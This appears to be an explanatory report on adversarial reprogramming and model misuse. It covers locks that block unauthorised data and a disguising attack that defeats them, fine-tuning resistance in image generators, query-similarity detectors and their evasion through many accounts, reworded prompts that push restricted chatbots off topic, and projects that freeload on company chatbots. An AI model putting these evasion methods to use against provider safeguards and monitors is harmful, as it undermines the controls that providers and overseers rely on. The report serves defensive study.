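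D is a scaled and capped version of a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. The similarity of two feature vectors z and z′ is exp(−‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The discrepancy is the average similarity between two authorised examples, plus the average between two unauthorised ones, minus twice the average between an authorised and an unauthorised example. It is 0 when the two groups have the same distribution and approaches 2 when they form tight clusters far from each other.

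The lock worked well on digits. A classifier trained on digits with varied backgrounds ordinarily identifies 97.0% of plain MNIST digits correctly. The lock cut this to 11.7%, about chance, while accuracy on the authorised digits fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. When the developer doesn't know which data to block, the method generates variants of the authorised data and trains the model to fail on them. This didn't always block other data fully. One classifier trained on synthetic digits still identified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 60.4% without the lock.

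Another version works only on images that carry a faint authorised pattern, much as a password-locked model needs its password. Wang and colleagues left to later work the question of whether someone could forge the pattern. Even with the genuine pattern, accuracy on other digit datasets was at most 42.7%.

The robustness tests used six methods for removing watermarks from models, including fine-tuning and pruning. Accuracy on the blocked images stayed between 9% and 17%. All six methods change the weights, so the tests did not cover an adversary who changes only the images.

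### Disguising the forbidden data

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested that adversary in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*. They trained a network to redraw forbidden images in the style of authorised ones. A second network was trained to distinguish the redrawn images from real authorised ones, which forced the disguise to improve. A third converted each redrawn image back, and the training penalised any difference from the original, so the disguise had to preserve what the picture showed. The full method also queried the locked model and adjusted the disguise until the model's confidence and mix of answers resembled those on authorised data.

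The table shows accuracy on forbidden images in per cent. STL-10 covers similar subjects to CIFAR-10, but its pictures are three times as wide and three times as high. VisDA pairs computer renderings of objects with real photographs. CUTI-domain is a locking method from 2023. The percentages in the column headings are the share of the authorised data that the adversary had.

| Authorised data | Forbidden data | Lock | No attack | Disguise, 0.5% | Disguise, 1% | Fine-tuning, 1% |
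|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Original | 9.8 | 54.6 | 61.4 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.0 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 60.3 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | Original | 11.0 | 38.8 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9 | 44.9 | 43.5 | 55.9 |
| VisDA renderings | VisDA photographs | Original | 6.7 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 11.1 |
| VisDA renderings | VisDA photographs | CUTI-domain | 10.0 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 33.5 |

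The last column shows the best of three fine-tuning attacks, all of which need access to the weights. With 1% of the authorised data, changing only the images recovered more than fine-tuning did in four of the six cases.

Classifiers often struggle with unfamiliar kinds of pictures even without a lock, so these figures should be compared with an unlocked model's accuracy. In a benchmark from *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), an ordinary classifier trained on either CIFAR-10 or STL-10 averaged 65.7% on the other. The disguise averaged 50.6% against the original lock and 54.1% against CUTI-domain, so it restored roughly three quarters of the accuracy the locks had removed. The comparison is approximate because the two studies trained their models separately.

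Although the disguising network is much more complex than a fixed pattern of pixels, it almost certainly doesn't do the classification itself, because it is trained without labels. It learns only how authorised pictures look, and the locked model still has to recognise the cat or the lorry.

The lock is vulnerable because it depends on a property unrelated to the task. Authorised and unauthorised images show the same objects but differ in style, resolution or setting. The model must detect that difference to refuse, but an adversary can change it without changing the object. If a disguised image has the same features as an authorised one, the rest of the network must treat the two alike. Xiang and colleagues plotted the features from the layer before the final classification and found that the disguised images clustered with the authorised ones.

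The attack recovers less accuracy when it is harder to make one kind of image look like another. Making a sharp STL-10 image look like a coarse CIFAR-10 one mostly requires removing detail, while the reverse requires adding detail the image lacks. Turning photographs into convincing renderings is harder still, and the attack recovered only 11 to 15 points of accuracy in that case.

The adversary needs some authorised data, which Xiang and colleagues consider realistic because a legitimate customer may have it or someone may steal it. The adversary hardly needs the model's outputs. A simpler version of the attack, which learned the disguise without querying the model, reached 59.6% on STL-10 against the original lock, compared with 61.4% for the full method. A provider that monitors queries would therefore see nothing until the adversary started using the disguise.

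### What the lock costs on authorised data

A defence has to make the withheld task fail without harming performance on legitimate inputs, which is difficult when both rely on the same features. Hong and colleagues measured this effect by training locked classifiers on nine groups of datasets. Results for three groups appear below, giving per cent accuracy on authorised and then on forbidden data. Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in several styles, such as photographs and drawings. H-NTL and CUPI-domain are locking methods from 2024.

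| Training | CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2 / 65.7 | 66.4 / 36.9 | 45.6 / 9.9 |
| Original lock | 83.9 / 9.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 7.6 / 1.4 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 14.0 / 2.0 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 33.3 / 2.1 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 0.8 / 0.3 |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the locks reduced authorised users' accuracy by one to five points. On Office-Home, the original lock preserved authorised accuracy but blocked almost nothing, while CUPI-domain blocked the forbidden data by ruining the model. The trade-off was worst on DomainNet, where the locks reduced accuracy on authorised pictures by 12 to 45 points. There was little to block there, because the ordinary classifier was right on only 9.9% of the forbidden pictures.

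Another approach is to leave less in the model to reuse. *SnatchML* (2024) describes attacks that use a model's spare capacity for a different task without any access to its training, and proposes two defences. One trains the model to unlearn a potentially malicious task while it learns its original task, so the developer must identify the malicious task in advance. The other searches for the smallest model that keeps the original accuracy. This doesn't require a list of forbidden tasks, but it cannot remove features that the original task also needs. Many of the same features are useful for recognising house cats and tigers, so a small classifier for one may still be useful for the other.

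### Training against changes to the weights

Non-fine-tunable learning addresses a different threat, in which the adversary has a copy of the model and trains it further. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing unsafe images. Many image generators rely on a separate filter, which anyone with the code can delete. Patronus instead retrains the decoder, the part that turns the model's internal features into a picture, so that unsafe features produce a blank image.

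Ordinary fine-tuning could undo that training, so the developers simulate it. They make a temporary copy of the model, fine-tune the copy on unsafe images as an attacker would, and measure how far its outputs are from blank. The original weights θ then change according to

θ ← θ − η ∇L(φ(θ))

where φ(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, L is the measured distance from a blank output, and η is the step size. Repeating this with different kinds of fine-tuning moves the model to a state from which it is hard to relearn the unsafe images. A second loss preserves its performance on harmless ones.

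Li and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by Patronus and by two earlier defences on 200 unsafe examples. They then scored how well the resulting images matched unsafe prompts, on a scale where a blank image gets about 15 or 16. One earlier defence reached 32.5 after one update and the other 34.2 within ten, while Patronus stayed at about 17.5 for 500 updates. Patronus began to fail when the attacker had more than 2,000 examples and 500 updates, which the researchers describe as a tenfold increase in data and a 25-fold increase in computation. They acknowledge that no defence can resist an attacker with unlimited resources, who could always train a new model.

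Quality on harmless prompts barely changed, and the defence wrongly blocked about 1% of them. This is a much better trade-off than the locks achieved on DomainNet, perhaps because it is easier to separate unsafe images from harmless ones than to separate two drawings of the same object in different styles.

SOPHON, an earlier method of this kind, did badly in the benchmark by Hong and colleagues. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forbidden data raised the protected model's accuracy on such data from 24.8% to 72.9%. That was the highest accuracy after fine-tuning among the five methods tested, although SOPHON was the only one designed to resist fine-tuning. The result may understate what SOPHON can do, because it needs very long training and the benchmark limited training to 50 passes through the data.

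Resistance to fine-tuning does not by itself restrict someone who controls only the inputs. To restrict such a user, Patronus relies on its decoder, which acts on the features regardless of which prompt produced them. Li and colleagues generated five images from each prompt in three collections of adversarial text prompts. On the unprotected model, 40% to 85% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, compared with 1% to 3% under Patronus. An adversary who could feed learned vectors into the model instead of text would have more freedom to search for unsafe features that the decoder fails to recognise.

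### A network that changes from query to query

An adversarial program exploits the responses of one particular network. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to block such programs by varying the network between runs. They divided it into blocks and gave each block several interchangeable channels with the same structure but different weights. Each run uses one randomly chosen channel per block. With two blocks of 30 channels, there are 900 possible paths, and an adversarial program has to work on most of them.

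The developers train the first block's channels separately, freeze them, and then train the next block while the first switches between its channels at random, so every path learns the original task. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.17% to between 78.69% and 78.93%.

For the reprogramming test, the adversary had white-box access and wanted to make the CIFAR-10 classifier classify MNIST digits. The additive program of 2018 performed poorly on this small network, so Wang and colleagues used a stronger input transformation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of a small patch of the original. With 3×3-pixel patches, the unprotected model reached 95.07% accuracy. Random switching reduced the accuracy significantly, and by more than the three other randomised defences tested. The researchers show this result only as curves over 50 rounds of training and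 give no final accuracy for the protected model.

Each update in the search used a different path, so the adversary was already averaging over the randomness to some extent. In their tests on ordinary adversarial examples, Wang and colleagues also tried an adversary who averages ten gradients before every step, which raised the success rate only marginally. They did not repeat this test for reprogramming, where it matters more because someone who needs a single program for all future inputs can justify a much longer search than someone who needs to alter one image.

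The defence also depends on the provider running the model and controlling how it switches between paths, because anyone with a downloaded copy can choose one path and keep using it.

### Looking for similar queries

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and monitor how people use it. Zeroth-order search repeatedly sends the same picture with slightly different programs, which is unusual for a customer. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed a detector for such patterns in misclassification attacks (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019), and Zheng and colleagues applied it to reprogramming in 2022.

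The detector uses a small network to convert each query into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers, and stores them by account. When a new query arrives, it finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and computes their average distance from the new one. If that distance is below a threshold, the provider blocks the account. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, sent in random order, would trigger a false alarm.

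Since the detector must store 50 queries before it can evaluate the next one, it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. The table shows how close the detector came to that maximum when the adversary reprogrammed ResNet 50 for the two medical tasks. In the rows marked "AlexNet first", the adversary only refined a program already trained on another classifier.

| New task | Search | Queries | Alarms | Share of possible alarms (%) | Accuracy of the program (%) |
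|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | From scratch | 134,400 | 2,237 | 84.9 | 78.2 |
| Retinopathy | AlexNet first | 26,400 | 461 | 89.1 | 82.2 |
| Retinopathy | AlexNet first | 14,400 | 193 | 68.4 | 77.6 |
| Skin lesions | From scratch | 51,480 | 973 | 96.4 | 79.1 |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet first | 8,580 | 144 | 85.6 | 80.4 |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet first | 4,680 | 73 | 79.6 | 75.9 |

Across all the experiments, the detector raised 83% to 97% of the possible alarms against searches from scratch and 68% to 89% against the refined programs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the detector remains effective in both cases. But the adversary loses one account with every alarm, so the number of alarms matters more than the percentage. For skin lesions, preparing the program on AlexNet reduced the number of accounts lost from 973 to 144.

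The shortest searches sent each picture only six times, so any 51 queries must have included at least nine different pictures, yet the detector still raised most of the possible alarms. It was therefore reacting to the resemblance between different medical images, or to the frame they shared, as well as to repeated copies. An honest customer who sends many ordinary pictures of one subject might trigger it too. The false alarm rate of 0.1% doesn't cover this case because it was measured on a varied mix of photographs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which similarity-based detectors may flag as malicious.

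Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed unlimited memory for storing queries and did not test an adversary who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. In the paper that proposed their own detector, Chen and colleagues had already introduced attacks designed to evade such detectors. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that adaptive attackers can adjust their changes to keep the queries just dissimilar enough to avoid detection.

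### Spreading the queries or avoiding them

A detector that examines each account separately is weak against someone with many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the original detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, which left it open to a persistent attacker who used several accounts. Its own detector compares each query with those from all users. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) explains that this design assumes extra accounts are easy to create. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), detectors of this kind have reduced the success rate of leading misclassification attacks to as low as 0%, though later attacks have bypassed *Blacklight*. Pooling all users' queries also makes it more likely that similar pictures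 from two innocent customers will be matched.

A detector that stores past queries cannot catch a search run elsewhere, such as on a downloaded copy of the model. It might still detect that all the inputs share a frame, particularly when a small picture sits inside a large one, but Zheng and colleagues counted alarms only during the search. Methods that send only ordinary pictures, such as training a local model on the service's answers or reinterpreting its scores, leave even less to detect.

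Filtering inputs could in principle stop programs regardless of where the adversary trained them. *Everyone's a little bit racist* states that input sanitisation (cleaning or altering inputs before they reach the model) disrupts reprogramming. This is plausible for faint patterns that depend on exact pixel values. A program that occupies a large frame is harder to remove without damaging legitimate pictures, and a disguise that makes a forbidden photograph resemble an authorised one leaves no obvious pattern to remove.

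The experiments on these defences used image models that received pictures or text, so they provide no direct evidence about soft prompts for language models. An interface that accepts only text keeps soft prompts out, but once the developer publishes the weights, the only protection left is whatever the developer trained into the model.

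## Evidence from deployed systems

Tsai and colleagues showed in 2020 that an adversarial program can work on a commercial service. Reports from 2023 to 2026 describe much unauthorised use of live AI services outside research. But none of the cases below involved an optimised input, and people who wanted a company's chatbot to do unrelated work usually asked it directly.

### The lack of known optimised attacks

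Real attackers seem to use gradients rarely, if at all. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and academia, could not identify anyone who computed gradients for a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for a similar finding about intrusion detectors, which watch a network for signs of an attack. These findings apply only partly to reprogramming, because outsiders can query a chatbot or an online classifier, which they normally can't do with an intrusion detector, and anyone can compute gradients on a model whose weights are public.

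Some attacks on live systems are demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented "real-world" attacks and puts those that academics carried out without malice in a separate category, because it is unclear who else would want to perform them. The 2020 tests on Clarifai's classifiers fit this category.

The lack of known cases is still weak evidence that nobody reprograms live services. An adversary can learn a program on a public copy of a model, so the provider sees only the finished inputs. Even unrelated questions typed into a support chatbot are hard to notice. In *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article from CIO.com, the security specialist Nik Kale explains that they don't show up in reports of unusual costs because the system treats them as ordinary customer conversations.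 Many of the known chatbot cases came to light because users posted screenshots or published their code. Someone who used an adversarial program for theft or a forbidden task would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Company chatbots that did unrelated work

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, tested how general its ChatGPT-based chatbot was by asking it for a Python script. It wrote one, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and other visitors were soon discussing films and politics with it. Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar* reports that the vendor, Fullpath, said this was not normal shopper behaviour and released an update that identifies and bans pranksters. Gizmodo's reporter then got another dealership's chatbot to talk about Harry Potter and espionage before the service blocked the conversation.

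Later chatbots had the same problem. The Information reported in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that the start-up Sierra apologised to the clothing company Gap after someone got Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The reporter also asked the chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of 20, and it recommended two to three bottles. In April 2026, CIO.com reproduced users' claims that Amazon's customer service chatbot would do unrelated work, such as writing code and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

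These anecdotes show that such restrictions fail, but not how often. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) studied 181 Android apps that use language models. They got past the restrictions in 28 of the 46 apps that limited the model to certain topics. Some of these bypasses involved tampering with the app or its network traffic, so the figure overstates what an adversary could do with inputs alone.

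In the study, 68 apps limited how many characters users could type. The limit failed in the 63 apps that enforced it only in the text box, and held in the five that checked the length on the company's server. Theoretical results about short inputs therefore apply to a service only if the service itself rejects long ones.

### Why a plain request is enough

Most of these chatbots run on a general language model that can already write code and recipes. The company restricts the model with a topic filter or a system prompt, which is text describing the model's job. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, and the model receives it in the same input as the user's request. Kale calls it "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". The user only has to select a skill the model learned in training, which, according to the theory, is what prompts do best. By contrast, the ImageNet classifier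 of 2018 needed an optimised frame because it had never counted squares and could not follow instructions.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well instructions confine a model. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants and ran them on 20 open-weight models. They asked legitimate questions, unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions reworded by another language model to resemble the assistant's usual topic. The rewording model followed general instructions and used no gradients. The table gives English results, in per cent, for the larger of the two models tested in each family, except for Qwen, where the researchers tested ten.

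| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Reworded unrelated questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion weights | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen-3, 235 billion | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 |
| Phi-4, 15 billion | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |

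Rewording unrelated questions raised the average share that Qwen, Llama and Gemma accepted from 12% to 83%. Mistral was the only model in the table that refused most of the reworded questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. The locks on image classifiers had a similar trade-off. Reminding Llama of its instructions improved its combined score for accepting and refusing correctly by 41%, so better prompts help. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow their instructions more reliably.

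A company could instead use a small model with little knowledge beyond the company's business, as Forrester analyst Kate Leggett recommends on CIO.com. Such a model would be unable to do unrelated tasks, rather than just forbidden to do them, but Leggett describes this as the most expensive option. In *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, Olson (2025) reports that some companies are giving up chatbots altogether because users can get them off topic despite the safeguards.

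### Taking computation without an adversarial program

Theft of computation, the first harm foreseen in 2018, now happens on a large scale by simpler means than adversarial reprogramming. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 513 open-source projects that take the free access a provider offers through its website or app and make it available to other programs. Together they draw on 64 services, and 93% of the projects date from 2026. In 83% of the 1,588 routes the researchers traced from a user's program to a model, the project imitates requests from the provider's own website or app.

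These projects have counterparts to the two functions that define reprogramming. Half of the routes rebuild the prompt or the conversation history in a form the service accepts. On 210 routes, the project converts the model's text into the structured commands that programming tools require. But programmers write these translations by hand, and the model performs a task it can already do for any user.

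About a fifth of the routes choose or rotate between accounts, which lets an operator combine several free allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or account sharing.

Most of the popular targets are general chatbots, where the projects break the terms of use but don't make the model do anything unusual. An exception is Pepper, the customer service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. When images of Pepper writing code spread online in spring 2026, a company spokesperson told CIO.com that the viral post was fake and that Pepper could not code. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, one developer then worked out how Pepper's chat page communicates with its server, and another connected Pepper to a programming tool. Chipotle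 changed its product to stop this. The viral post may have been fake, but the working project and Chipotle's response are better evidence that Pepper could write code.

Experts disagree about how much this costs companies. Kale estimates that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000. If 5% of conversations used ten times as many tokens as the rest, they would account for about a third of the total. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, expects less damage because most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models. The user's gain is also limited because free general chatbots exist. Kale notes, however, that these have usage limits, which many company chatbots lack.

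### How developers restrict leading models

Developers of leading models also want to withhold dangerous abilities, for example in cybersecurity. The table lists the main measures in late 2026 and how much someone who controls only the inputs can affect them.

| Measure | How it works | Effect of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Changes the weights so that the model declines certain requests | Direct, because the refusal depends on the input |
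| Input classifier | A separate model checks each request before the main model receives it | Direct, but the same input must also get the task done |
| Output classifier | A separate model checks each answer before the user receives it | Only through the main model's answer |
| Vetted access | The provider decides who may use the model | None |
| Delayed release | The developer holds back the model or its weights | None |

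A classifier makes an optimised attack harder because the same input has to pass the classifier and steer the main model. On a closed service, the adversary usually can't compute gradients for either. But an output classifier that looks for a recognisable answer could miss one that only the adversary can translate. Reprogramming makes this possible because the adversary chooses what each output means, as when "white shark" stood for "three" in a 2018 experiment.

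A classifier also has to run where users can't bypass it. Ibrahim and colleagues found eight apps that sent requests to a separate moderation model. In four of them, the app on the user's phone decided whether to forward the request to the main model, so an attacker could skip the moderation model and contact the main one directly.

Not every developer uses refusal training to withhold dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on the nonprofit SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the cyberattack tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, so an adversary would have had no refusal to overcome on these tasks.

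Z.ai was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. The company also held back the weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, so the delay apparently lasted about two months at most.

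### When an adversary would choose inputs

An adversary who can change a model's weights has little reason to search for an adversarial input, because brief fine-tuning usually recovers more of a suppressed ability than text prompts do. Someone who can only send text to a service is limited to hard prompts, which the provider's classifiers can examine.

Optimised inputs are most useful when an adversary can read a model's weights but can't alter the copy they want to use. This can happen when a company runs a published model on its own servers, or when a device accepts only software signed by its maker. Attacking the protected copy makes sense only if it offers something a downloaded copy lacks, such as free computation or a connection to private data. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some apps let their language models reach databases and other services. An adversary may want this access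 more than the model's abilities.

An optimiser has more freedom to change the input when a service accepts images or audio than when it accepts only text, because pixel values and sound samples can be adjusted in small steps. But millions of queries failed to find a useful pattern for LLaVA, so an adversary would want to learn the pattern on a public copy of the target or a closely related public model. If the target is closed and no such model exists, a pattern learned on another model may not transfer.

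A service that accepted raw embeddings would expose its model to soft prompts even if it kept the weights secret. An adversary might still need the weights, or a very long search, to find an effective prompt.

### The alternative of an open-weight model

An adversary can also avoid a restricted model by using a different one. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In an earlier report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates cover different models and tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

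An adversary who got past the restrictions on the best closed model would therefore be about half a year ahead of someone who downloads an open one, though the advantage may be smaller or absent for some tasks. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can also exploit such flaws.

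The open model has practical advantages too. The adversary can fine-tune it, nobody monitors the queries, and no provider can close the account or change the model without warning. However, a large model needs expensive hardware, so free access to someone else's service is still attractive for ordinary work such as programming.

A half-year advantage matters most for tasks that only the newest closed models can do. Developers can protect those models by vetting users or delaying release. An adversary without access can't send the model any input, and would first have to obtain an account from someone the provider had approved.
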